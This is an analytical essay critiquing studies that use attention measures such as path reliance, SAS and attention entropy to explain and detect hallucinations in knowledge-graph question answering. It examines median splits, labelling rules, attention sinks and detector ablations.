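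In its discussion of the two-step and table results, the paper acknowledges that the worst group changes and claims only two constant patterns: the safest group always combined low path reliance with high SAS, and the worst group always had low SAS. The published rates support both claims. Between groups with the same level of path reliance, low SAS came with a higher rate in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are small.

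Path reliance is less consistently related to hallucination. When SAS was high, high path reliance came with more hallucinations in all three tests. When SAS was low, it came with far more on two-step questions, far fewer on one-step questions and about as many on tables. The evidence that dispersion carries the higher risk therefore comes from one comparison with published rates, between the two low-SAS groups on one-step questions.

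The two-step results also conflict with a stronger claim that Li and colleagues inferred from the one-step rates, that weak semantic grounding (low SAS) is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for severe hallucination behavior". On two-step questions, the high/high group hallucinated 36.4% of the time, more than any one-step group, although its average SAS of 0.409 was above the one-step median.

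The low/low group was again the worst on three-step questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the reversal. If fixing on the path became dangerous only when a second step gave the model more chances to go wrong, the danger should have been even clearer with three steps.

Three-step MetaQA questions may resemble one-step questions more than their name suggests. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) found that a system limited to facts one step from the named entity did unexpectedly well on three-step questions but poorly on two-step ones. One example in the paper asks who directed the films written by the writer of *Blue Collar*. Those films include *Blue Collar*, so its director is a correct answer one step away. For that answer, Li and colleagues' search for shortest paths would find the single triple linking the film to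 its director and leave out the longer route through the writer.

Two-step questions may also be harder to understand. *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming* (2023) trained a system to translate MetaQA questions into logical queries. The two-step set was the hardest to learn and the three-step set the easiest, because the three-step questions vary less in wording. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on this benchmark.

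### How much the groups' attention differed

The labels "high" and "low" don't show how far apart the groups were, so the percentages below give each group's average path reliance, converted to path share.

| Path reliance | SAS | One-step | Two-step | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Low | High | 85% | 81% | 62% |
| Low | Low | 85% | 85% | 76% |
| High | Low | 88% | 91% | 89% |

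The one-step result comes from comparing two groups that were both strongly focused on the path, at about 85% and 88%. It therefore provides little evidence about attention that spreads across the subgraph, although it is supposed to show that dispersed attention is more dangerous than focused attention when SAS is low.

A small difference in the average could still matter, because path share is an average over all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. If 24 heads moved all their attention from the path to other triples and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 2.3 points, about the difference between the two groups. Those 24 heads might be important for copying the answer. Checking this would require path shares for individual heads, which Li and colleagues don't publish.

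The differences in attention also don't match the differences in risk. In the one-step comparison, path share differed by about 2 points and the hallucination rate by 11. On tables, the two high-SAS groups differed by 27 points in path share but only 3 points in hallucination rate. If path share were the main cause, the larger difference in attention should normally have had the larger effect. The high overall error rate on tables may hide part of that effect.

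### An inconsistency in the one-step figures

The published one-step figures imply two different overall hallucination rates. The first comes from the four groups. Let x be the fraction of answers in the high/high group. Because the medians put half the answers above each line, the low/low group must also contain x, and each of the other two groups must contain 0.5 − x. The overall rate, in percent, is then

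9.5x + 22.2x + 5.0(0.5 − x) + 10.9(0.5 − x) = 7.95 + 15.8x

Since x can't be negative, the rate must be at least 7.95%. The true rate should be higher, because x = 0 would leave the high/high and low/low groups empty. Path reliance and SAS had a correlation of −0.26, so if their scores follow bell curves, x is about 0.21 and the overall rate is about 11.2%.

The second estimate comes from the statistical tests. When a test compares the averages of two groups, the t value and the effect size d (the difference in standard deviations) have the relation

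t = d × √(N × p × (1 − p))

where N is the total number of answers and p is the fraction that are hallucinations. Rearranging gives

p(1 − p) = (t/d)² / N

For SAS, Li and colleagues report t = 10.96 and d = 0.60. With N = 5,000, p(1 − p) is 0.0667, so p is about 7.2%. For path reliance, t = 3.31 and d = 0.18 give about 7.3%. Rounding in the SAS figures could raise the rate to at most about 7.3%, so it doesn't explain why both results differ from the first estimate. The figures therefore can't all describe the same split and labels.

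The group rates also fit poorly with the finding that hallucinated answers had higher average path reliance. If x is 0.21, about 12% of the answers with low path reliance were hallucinations, compared with about 10% of those with high path reliance, so low path reliance was slightly riskier by this count. Both results could be true if a few hallucinated answers had very high path reliance and pulled up the average. Either way, the one-step data don't show a clear overall effect of path reliance.

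### What splitting at the median can hide

A median split puts two answers with path reliance of 0.726 and 0.728 in opposite groups, and two answers with 0.728 and 0.85 in the same group. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* explains that this loss of information generally weakens real effects. Splitting two correlated measures at once can also create false effects.

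*Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (Thoresen, 2019) gives an example with 377 medical students. When height was recorded as a number in centimetres, its effect on lung function was about the same for men and women. When Thoresen instead divided the students into the tallest tenth and the rest, height seemed to matter much less for women. Splitting at the median is safer than splitting off the top tenth, and creates no false pattern if both measures follow bell curves and have straight-line effects. But Thoresen cites earlier work by Maxwell and Delaney showing that a median split can create one when the measures are correlated and one of them has a curved effect.

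Hallucination risk may well be lowest at a moderate path share and rise on either side. Among the low-SAS groups, the hallucination rate was 22.2% and 18.4% in the two groups with a path share of about 85%, 10.9% at 88%, and 54.4% at 91%. If risk does follow such a curve, the one-step and two-step results don't conflict, because the two tests would cover different parts of it. These four points come from different kinds of questions, though, so they are only a reason to look for a curve. Plotting the hallucination rate against path share within a single set of questions would be one way to check.

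Even after the splits, groups with the same SAS label differ in average SAS. Among one-step answers with "high" SAS, the average was 0.452 when path reliance was low and 0.421 when it was high. The gap was larger on two-step questions (0.470 and 0.409) and larger still on tables (0.712 and 0.479). The safest group therefore had the highest SAS as well as low path reliance, so its low hallucination rate may not be due to its broader attention at all.

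This problem hardly affects the comparison behind the reversal. In the two low-SAS groups, average SAS was 0.340 and 0.344 on one-step questions, and 0.316 and 0.321 on two-step questions. Differences this small are unlikely to explain why the rate halved in one test and tripled in the other.

### How wrong answers affect the measures

Path reliance measures attention while the model writes its answer, so the choice of answer can affect it. On one-step questions, most wrong names in the prompt are in triples off the path, like "Leonardo DiCaprio" in triple 3. Copying one of these names should lower path reliance.

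In two-step questions, the path itself is an extra source of wrong answers. A model that stops halfway and answers "Christopher Nolan" copies a name from the path triples, so its path reliance and SAS can both be high. This would help explain why the rate in the high/high group rose from 9.5% on one-step questions to 36.4% on two-step ones.

A model may also write a name that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "Dunkirk". It then has no triple to copy from, so there is no reason to expect high path reliance or high SAS. The low/low group on one-step questions could contain many such answers. If so, dispersed attention would result from answering from memory rather than cause the error.

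These explanations are easy to test by recording whether each wrong answer is the intermediate entity, another name in the subgraph or a name from outside it. If stopping halfway accounts for most two-step errors with high path reliance, the problem is a missed second step, not a general excess of focus. Even then, the 54.4% rate in the high/low group would have no obvious explanation.

### Other differences between the questions

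*Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming* notes that most MetaQA questions have several correct answers. Long answer lists can raise both path reliance and the hallucination rate, and the effect can be large on two-step questions. If the correct answers are 5 films by one director, the path contains 6 triples. If there are 12 films, it contains 13. Attention spread evenly over 20 equally long triples would give a path reliance of −0.40 with 5 films and 0.30 with 12. If the model names one correct film each time and every title is one word, only the answer to the 12-film question falls below the F1 threshold.

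If the scoring accepts a match with any one listed film, however, a longer list makes a correct label more likely, and the bias is in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues don't report how many path triples two-step questions typically have. Path shares varied more between the two-step groups, as we would expect if the number of path triples also varied more. For questions with 20 or more path triples, the prompt may contain no other triples, because the procedure keeps the whole path before adding neighbours. A path share measured over the subgraph would then be 100%, whichever triples the model attended to.

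The type of question could create a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues' two-step set covers 21 types of question, such as questions that go from a film to its director and then to the director's other films. *ReasoningLM* (2024) reports 161 wording templates for one-step questions, 210 for two-step and 150 for three-step.

Suppose one type of question always has a path share of 85% and a hallucination rate of 15%, and another always has a path share of 91% and a hallucination rate of 50%. Within each type, attention would be unrelated to errors. But if we pooled the two types and split the answers at the median path share, the group with more attention on the path would have a much higher hallucination rate.

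Question types can differ in path share for reasons unrelated to the model. If a question leads from one film to another, every person, genre or year the two films share adds a two-triple path. Inception and Interstellar, for example, share a director and a genre. A shared actor would bring the total to three paths and six path triples for a single answer. A question that leads from an actor through a film to its release year has fewer such paths.

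Answer length matters because path reliance and SAS are averages over the answer's tokens. After writing "Christopher", a model can often predict "Nolan" without looking at the triples again, so long names contain more tokens that need little evidence. In a list, the model can also attend to earlier names while writing later ones. If that attention counts as off the path, long answers will tend to have lower path reliance. Length also seems to predict whether an answer is labelled a hallucination, since Li and colleagues' detector improved considerably when they added features such as the answer's length and number of commas.

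Li and colleagues built the subgraphs around the correct answer, so attention that leaves the path usually lands on a fact about the same films or people. The comparison is therefore useful for testing whether nearby facts help or distract a model, but it is a poor measure of the harm from unrelated facts, which real retrieval systems sometimes return.

The repeated triples in the 2025 version could add another bias. For a film with only 5 facts in the graph, each fact would appear four times in a list of 20. If the measure counts every copy of the path triple, attention spread evenly over the list gives a path share of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a film with 20 different facts. Films with few facts are probably less well known, so Llama-2-7b-chat may have learned less about them in training. Obscurity could then raise both path reliance and the error rate without either causing the other.

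A fairer comparison would match answers on question type, number of correct answers, number of path triples and answer length, and keep path reliance and SAS as continuous scores. If the reversal between one-step and two-step questions remained after matching, it would be much stronger evidence that whether focus or dispersion is riskier depends on the question. The test would need a larger sample, because the roughly 430 two-step answers are spread over 21 question types, an average of about 20 per type.

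## How well attention measures detect hallucinated answers

An attention measure could help detect hallucinations even if attention doesn't cause them. Li and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers to one-step MetaQA questions. They sampled 37,500 questions from the training set, collected answers from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and computed path reliance and SAS for each answer. Their classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. They used 80% of the sample for training and 20% for validation, then tested the detector on a separate set of 9,947 questions.

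### Path reliance and SAS as detectors

Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, which means that they retrained the detector with some of its inputs removed.

| Inputs to the detector | AUC, Llama-2-7B | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Path reliance | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Path reliance and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Path reliance, SAS and six surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

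The surface features describe only the text of the answer: its length, repetitiveness, average word length, share of distinct words, counts of commas and question marks, and whether it has the prefix "ans:".

Path reliance alone was barely better than guessing for Llama and no better for Qwen. Adding it to SAS raised the AUC by only 0.025 for Llama and 0.040 for Qwen. The decision trees could have picked up more complex patterns, such as risk being lowest at moderate path reliance or concentrated in answers with both low path reliance and low SAS. On one-step questions, path reliance seems to contain little information of this kind.

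Path reliance might do better on two-step questions, for which Li and colleagues didn't train a detector. The t values imply an AUC of about 0.74 for path reliance and 0.68 for SAS, assuming that the scores follow bell curves and that the test used about 430 answers, as its published rates suggest. Differences between the questions, such as the number of correct answers, could explain part of this performance.

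In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues report results of 0.8328 and 0.8506 for path reliance and SAS alone. These match the 2025 results for the detector that also used the surface features to the fourth decimal place, and recall, the share of hallucinations caught, is identical too. The 2026 table omits the 2025 results for the two measures without surface features, 0.657 and 0.673. Li and colleagues no longer mention the surface features and write that the two measures "alone" enable the detector. A newly trained detector would be very unlikely to reproduce all four figures exactly, so the row in the 2026 table is almost certainly mislabelled.

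The error affects two of their conclusions. They present the jump of about 0.20 from SAS alone to both measures as evidence that the measures complement each other, but the real gain was 0.025 to 0.040. They also report that the detector beat all six existing methods they tested. For Llama, the full detector did beat the best of these, embedding divergence, which had an AUC of 0.691, but path reliance and SAS without surface features reached only 0.657. For Qwen, the two measures alone beat every alternative, none of which scored above 0.504.

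Those alternatives were weak baselines. According to the 2025 appendix, embedding divergence compares the answer with the question and does not use the triples. Path reliance and SAS require the correct answer, and anyone who has it can compare it directly with the model's reply.

### What the surface features may detect

Adding surface features to the two internal measures, path reliance and SAS, raised the AUC by about 0.18 for both models. This was a larger gain than the internal measures alone had achieved over the guessing level of 0.5. Li and colleagues don't report a test of the surface features alone, so we can't tell whether path reliance and SAS added anything to them.

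Part of the gain could come from the labelling rule. Suppose the correct answer is "Christopher Nolan" and the model gives that name in a reply of 12 words. Only two words match, so

F1 = 2 × 2 / (12 + 2) ≈ 0.29

The reply is correct, but it scores below the 0.3 threshold and so counts as a hallucination. Li and colleagues clean the replies before scoring them, which may prevent some of these errors. A missing "ans:" prefix could cause a similar problem if the cleaning step uses it to find the answer.

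Their description of the detector also mentions labels based on exact match, without the F1 threshold. If they applied that rule literally, a model that named 11 of 12 correct films would be labelled as hallucinating. Longer lists are harder to match exactly, so the number of commas in an answer would help predict the label.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents this problem in ordinary question answering, where researchers often label answers by applying the same threshold of 0.3 to ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct. The detectors' scores also depended on the choice of label. For Mistral-7B on one question set, perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability, had an AUC of 0.852 with the overlap labels but 0.584 when another language model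 judged correctness.

Even with the better labels, answer length alone had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73 across two models and three question sets, close to the AUCs of several elaborate detectors. Wrong answers tend to be longer in these data, so a detector may reasonably use length. But its success is then not evidence about attention, and any attention measure that varies with length can appear to work for the same reason.

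### Keeping the attention heads separate

Attention-based detectors are older than path reliance. Chuang and colleagues introduced one, Lookback Lens, in 2024. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using the share of attention that each response token gives to the prompt. For one head, this share is the sum of the weights on all prompt tokens. Computing the share doesn't require the correct answer, but it can't distinguish attention to the right triple from attention to a wrong one, because both are in the prompt.

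Path reliance makes that distinction but averages over all heads, which can hide a strong signal. Suppose 3 of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads behave very differently when the model hallucinates, with averages 2 standard deviations apart. Each of these heads alone would have an AUC of 0.92. If all the heads vary independently and by the same amount, and the other 1,021 carry no signal, the difference in the overall average is

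3 × 2 / √1024 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations

That corresponds to an AUC of 0.55, the value Li and colleagues found for Llama. Their result is therefore compatible with a few heads being very informative, but it isn't evidence that any are. Averaging also cancels opposite changes. If one head moves 0.3 of its attention off the path and another moves 0.3 onto it, path reliance stays the same.

LUCID, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, avoids both problems by keeping a separate value for each head, layer, entity and relation. They trained its graph neural network on answers that Readi produced for ComplexWebQuestions, then tested it on three other question sets and on two other systems as well as Readi. The table gives LUCID's AUC in each setting, with the highest AUC among 15 other detectors in brackets.

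| System | GrailQA | WebQSP | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readi | 0.805 (0.820) | 0.791 (0.764) | 0.762 (0.753) |
| Think-on-Graph | 0.771 (0.760) | 0.737 (0.719) | 0.783 (0.764) |
| StructGPT | 0.796 (0.795) | 0.721 (0.726) | 0.812 (0.813) |

LUCID had the highest AUC in six of the nine settings and averaged 0.775, compared with 0.748 for the chunk version of *ReDeEP*. These scores are far above 0.55, but separate heads may not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used different questions and human labels, and they also gave LUCID the graph's structure and the similarity between each relation and the question.

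LUCID's ablation is more informative about attention. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the attention values with random numbers, and moderately when they removed the similarity scores. It also fell when they replaced the graph neural network with an ordinary network that ignores the links between entities. The version with random numbers still had the whole graph, so the size and shape of the subgraph alone can't explain LUCID's success.

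Response length might explain part of the attention measures' success at detecting hallucinations. Each response token also attends to earlier response tokens, which leaves less attention for the triples as the response grows. The attention values may therefore reflect how long the response is. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing whether length alone predicts hallucination.

They also tried hidden states, the model's internal vectors, in place of attention. This version did only slightly better than the one with random numbers, and they conclude that hidden states offer "limited benefit". But they averaged the hidden-state values over layers and heads, while they kept the attention values separate. The small improvement may be due to the averaging rather than a weakness of hidden states.

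Volodichev and colleagues found hidden states more useful than attention. They trained classifiers on either 64 hidden-state features or seven attention features pooled over selected heads, all taken from Qwen3 models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, hidden states scored an F1 of 0.742 against 0.631 for attention on HaluBench, and 0.634 against 0.545 on TRIVIA+. Both datasets contain answers with source texts. On RAGTruth questions, the scores were closer, and which features did better depended on the size of the model. Adding attention features to a detector significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset and never significantly reduced it. In these tests, attention added some information that the hidden-state features had missed.

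LUCID is also accurate enough to be useful. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer every question, then sent only the questions whose answers LUCID flagged to the larger Qwen3-235B. With Readi on GrailQA, this raised exact-match accuracy from 69.18% to 76.34%, less than one point below the larger model's score. It cost $11.00, compared with $31.13 for using the larger model on every question. If every question costs about the same, the larger model handled 35% of them and achieved 91% of the accuracy gain it would have achieved by handling them all. Sending it a random 35% would achieve only about 35% of that gain.

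### Attention entropy on HaluEval

The strongest published result for attention entropy comes from Aiersilan, who measured it at the last token of each answer. On HaluEval-QA, first-layer entropy had an AUC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. Entropy was higher for hallucinated answers, which Aiersilan explains by suggesting that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the supplied passage when the passage supports the answer.

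The result did not hold on three datasets without supporting passages. Even with the best of three layers chosen for each model, the AUC ranged from 0.489 to 0.774. This fits Aiersilan's explanation, because without a passage the model has no evidence to attend to.

However, HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers also differ in length and wording. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), the correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and the shorter answer in each pair is the correct one 95.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only which words an answer contains reaches an AUC of 0.966. Volodichev and colleagues report an AUC of 0.970 for answer length alone. Both AUCs are higher than the best result for attention entropy.

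The choice of layer is another reason for doubt. In the first layer, attention weights depend only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has combined information from different tokens. The weights therefore can't reflect whether the passage as a whole supports the answer, though they might reflect whether the answer's last word also appears in the passage, or just whether the answer ends with a name or a full stop. Aiersilan reports no control for length or final token, so the HaluEval result is poor evidence that dispersed attention signals hallucination.

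Another of Aiersilan's datasets controls for length much better. It pairs true and false statements that differ in a single substantive token, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" as the capital of France. The best layer's AUC was 0.639 for Llama, 0.683 for Qwen and 0.774 for Mistral. So some signal remains when the answers have nearly the same form, although these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen on the test data.

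The same problem affects the hidden-state classifiers that Aiersilan tested, which scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. On TruthfulQA, a harder dataset whose wrong answers resemble common human errors, they scored 0.904 to 0.925, while attention entropy scored at most 0.603.

### Entropy in mathematics and across model families

More and Pawar compared how well attention features and measures of the model's confidence in its output predicted which maths solutions from small Qwen2.5 models were wrong.

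| Questions | Model | AUC, output confidence | AUC, attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The largest gain comes from only 254 solutions. More and Pawar calculated their very small p-values from 50 overlapping splits of the same data, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also didn't test between-layer dispersion, the measure they propose, separately from the other attention features.

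More and Pawar's classifier gave large weights, with opposite signs, to the mean and maximum attention entropy over a solution. A high maximum predicted failure, and they interpret this high value as a sudden loss of focus. But a longer solution has more steps where a high value can occur, and attention entropy tends to rise as the text grows. If wrong solutions are longer, the maximum will predict failure even without a loss of focus. A classifier based on solution length would have tested this.

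The relation between dispersion and hallucination also varies by model. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, treated attention as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are links. They analysed answers given without retrieved facts to TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, two sets of general questions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed almost no difference in average entropy, but in most of their heads, tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was hallucinated. A rule that flags diffuse attention could therefore work for Llama but fail for Phi-4.

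Jalilifard and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on features from each head, including entropy and how much attention tokens give to other tokens. Its AUC ranged from 0.735 to 0.853 across four models, two question sets and two sampling temperatures. Adding entropy to the other features raised the AUC by 0.004 to 0.017. The gains for Phi-4 were all above 0.011, even though its average entropy hardly differed between correct and hallucinated answers. This weakly suggests that separate heads contain information that averaging removes, though the classifier also had more features.

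Attention sinks could distort the attention measures, which also can't distinguish a model's failure to use context from a lack of knowledge. The prompts contained no retrieved facts, so many of the errors probably came from missing knowledge. The differences between models may change when the prompt contains the answer.

### Detection with another model's attention

A detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. Volodichev and colleagues gave small Qwen3 models a source text, a question and another model's answer, then used the small models' internal signals to judge whether the source supported the answer. On two of three datasets, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a higher F1 than the best of nine language models prompted as judges. The method would work for commercial models whose attention weights are not public.

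Extracting attention statistics takes little extra time. With Qwen3-8B, extracting the statistics used by five published detectors increased processing time by 16% for texts of 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% for texts of 35,000 tokens.

Aiersilan's experiments were similar, since the models read answers that the benchmarks supplied. In both cases, attention was measured while a model read a finished answer. If a model's attention spreads out when it reads "Leonardo DiCaprio" as the director of Inception, the reason may be that the triples don't support that answer. The model that wrote the answer could still have focused narrowly on triple 3.

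## Whether attention weights show or control what the model uses

An attention measure can help detect hallucinations without showing which facts the model used. Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output years before anyone applied them to knowledge graphs.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, studied networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each network read the words in sequence, took an attention-weighted average of their vectors, and based its prediction on that average. Jain and Wallace ran three tests:

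1. They compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. The measures usually agreed only weakly.
2. They shuffled the weights among the words. The prediction often barely changed.
3. They searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. They often found some.

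For example, in the film graph, suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Nolan" in triple 1 for the question "Who directed Inception?" Triple 4 also contains "Nolan", as the director of Interstellar. If the value vectors of the two "Nolan" tokens are similar, the head's attention could move to triple 4 with almost no change in what the head contributes to the answer. The path share would still fall from 0.8 to nearly 0, because triple 4 is off the path.

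In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights in text classifiers to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the predicted class. They then removed items one by one until the class changed. Choosing items by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each one, generally took fewer removals than choosing them by attention weight. They concluded that attention weights predict importance only roughly.

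Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time without changing the rest of the network, although a network learns its attention weights and vectors together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They then gave the attention weights from each network to a simpler network that processed every word separately. It did better with the original weights than with the alternatives, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

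They also found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains predictions. More broadly, they argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the original.

All three papers mainly concern older networks, in which attention fed almost directly into the prediction. In Llama-2-7b-chat, most attention weights are many layers away from the answer. Li and colleagues accept that attention weights "are not faithful explanations of model decisions" but consider them useful for seeing how a model routes information. The weights can be misleading even for that purpose.

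### Large weights on small value vectors

A large attention weight on a value vector with a small norm adds little to the residual stream. Suppose again that each triple is a single token, and that a head divides its attention as follows.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Triple 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
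| Triple 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Triple 1 gets only 20% of the attention, but its contribution is almost three times as long as the first token's.

Real models often treat the first token this way. Gu and colleagues found that its key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets a high raw score because its key points unusually close to the direction of the queries. The score depends on the angle between query and key as well as on their lengths.

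*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains attention to the first token as a way for a head to leave the vectors nearly unchanged. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, for example, one head appears to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it can attend to the start token.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much such heads matter by removing one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that strongly favoured the start token hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Other heads may have compensated, but the result suggests that many heads do little on a given task. Path reliance still counts such a head as much as one that copies the director's name.

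### Tokens that contain information from other tokens

After a few layers, a token's vector no longer represents only that token. Suppose the tokens of triple 4 have taken in information from triple 1, which now makes up 30% of their content. If a later head puts 0.4 of its attention on triple 1 and 0.6 on triple 4, the share of its input that originally came from triple 1 is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

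For a one-step question, the path share would still be 0.40.

The order of the prompt matters because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Li and colleagues put the triples before the question, so the triples' vectors can't reflect the question, and the model has to identify the relevant triple while it processes the question or writes the answer. The question's tokens could pick up "Nolan" from triple 1 while the model processes them. If the answer tokens then attended to the question, the model would be using the path triple, but that attention would count as off the path when path reliance is calculated.

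Attention sinks limit this mixing to some extent. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compared how changing one token affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B with and without the start token, and concluded that the sink helps control how quickly information mixes. Without the start token, attention was spread much more evenly.

### Attention sinks and the 86% path share

Li and colleagues report a median path share of 86% for Llama-2-7b-chat on one-step questions, which is hard to reconcile with attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention the last token gives to the first in the base model, Llama-2-7B, using 256 longer texts of 4,096 tokens each. Outside the two bottom layers, the first token often received more than half of the attention, which makes the 86% figure even harder to reconcile with attention sinks.

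If it received exactly half of the attention in 30 of the 32 layers and none in the other two, its average share would be 47%, leaving at most 53% for the path triples. Li and colleagues' prompts are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, which probably makes the mismatch worse because sinks tend to be stronger in shorter texts.

Llama-2-7B also has a second sink. *House of Cards* (2024) found that it gives a lot of attention to the first full stop in an example text. In Li and colleagues' prompt, the first full stop is in the instruction, before any triples, so this attention should also count as off the path. Excluding the start token from the calculation would not solve the problem for every model either. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without a start token still form a sink at the first position.

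Calculating the shares over the subgraph's tokens alone would exclude both sinks, but 86% would still be surprisingly high. If 3 of 20 equally long triples are on the path, evenly spread attention gives a path share of 15%. To reach 86%, each path triple would need about 36 times as much attention as each of the others, on average across all 1,024 heads, and many of those heads probably have functions unrelated to finding the answer.

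Repeated triples could explain part of this. If a film had only five facts in the graph and three were on the path, repeating all five to fill the list would make 60% of the list path triples. Each path triple would then need only about four times as much attention as each other triple. Li and colleagues don't report how often they had to repeat triples.

The calculation could also have mistakenly counted the sink as part of the path. For example, the code might have found the positions of the path tokens within the list of triples, then looked up the same positions in the whole prompt. Because the path triples come first in the list, the tokens counted as path would then start at the first token of the prompt and include the sink. If the sink had 80% of the attention, the other tokens counted as path would need only 30% of the remainder to reach 86%.

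If this conjectured error is real, high path reliance would mostly mean that many heads were idle. If hallucinated answers had higher scores, the likely problem would be that the model drew too little on the triples, not that it focused too much on the path.

Li and colleagues say that their code is public, so other researchers should be able to check how they calculated the shares. It would also help to report attention separately for the first token, the instruction, the question, the path triples and the other triples.

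Even if the shares cover only the subgraph, their size is easy to misread. If the triples together receive 20% of a model's attention, the difference between a path share of 85% and one of 88% is only 0.6% of the total attention.

The path share also depends on whether the researchers calculated it for each head before averaging. Suppose one head puts 0.01 of its attention on the triples, including 0.009 on the path, while another puts 0.80 on the triples, including 0.40 on the path. Their path shares are 90% and 50%, which average 70%. Adding the two heads' attention before dividing gives 0.409 / 0.81, or about 50%. When the shares are averaged, a head that puts very little attention on the triples can raise the result substantially.

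### Scrambling a graph's connections

Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and suggest that interventions could clarify the mechanism. Changing something and measuring the effect on the output gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. But an intervention tests attention allocation only if the input and the rest of the model stay the same.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the input in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning a Wikipedia article to a subject. For each node, the model received up to 8 neighbours and up to 8 neighbours of each neighbour. Each node was a single token that summarised its text, whereas a question-answering prompt contains written triples.

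They then scrambled the connections in four ways. The mildest swapped whole groups of second-step nodes between neighbours, and the next swapped some of these nodes individually. The third shuffled nodes between the first and second steps, and the strongest also replaced some with unrelated nodes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Original | Groups swapped | Individual nodes swapped | Steps shuffled | Unrelated nodes added |
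|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| PubMed | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

On WikiCS and PubMed, mild scrambling made almost no difference. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises graph data but largely fails to use the connections. But the model may not have needed them, because swapping second-step nodes between neighbours leaves the same nodes in the input. If most of those nodes are about one subject, the model can classify the central article without knowing exactly how they connect.

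That shortcut should work less well on Roman-Empire, where only 5% of links join nodes of the same class. Accuracy there fell 18 points when the researchers shuffled the two steps, so the model had learned to use at least some of the structure. On Amazon, accuracy fell five points under the mildest scrambling and hardly any further under stronger scrambling.

These experiments test whether the model uses connections, not whether its attention is well allocated. The strongest scrambling also changes the content of the input, so the fall from 80.9% to 57.8% can't be attributed to lost connections alone. Guan and colleagues also measured attention and found that training increased attention from neighbours to the central node on Roman-Empire but decreased it on the datasets where the model made little use of the structure. This fits their account, but it is a correlation across a handful of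 datasets.

They also found that attention from ordinary text to the nodes roughly followed the graph, with neighbours getting more than the second-step nodes around them. Attention between nodes instead followed their position in the list and rose sharply for the last ones. If the same is true of triples, a model answering a two-step question could attend sensibly to each triple while writing its answer but still fail to connect triple 1 with triple 4. Path reliance would not detect this failure, because it includes only attention from the answer tokens.

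### Limiting which tokens can attend to each other

Guan and colleagues also changed attention directly by restricting which nodes could attend to each other. In the widest window, nodes could attend to all earlier nodes in the sampled graph. In narrower windows, nodes could attend only to nodes within three, two or one links. The researchers also tried letting nodes attend to later nodes as well as earlier ones.

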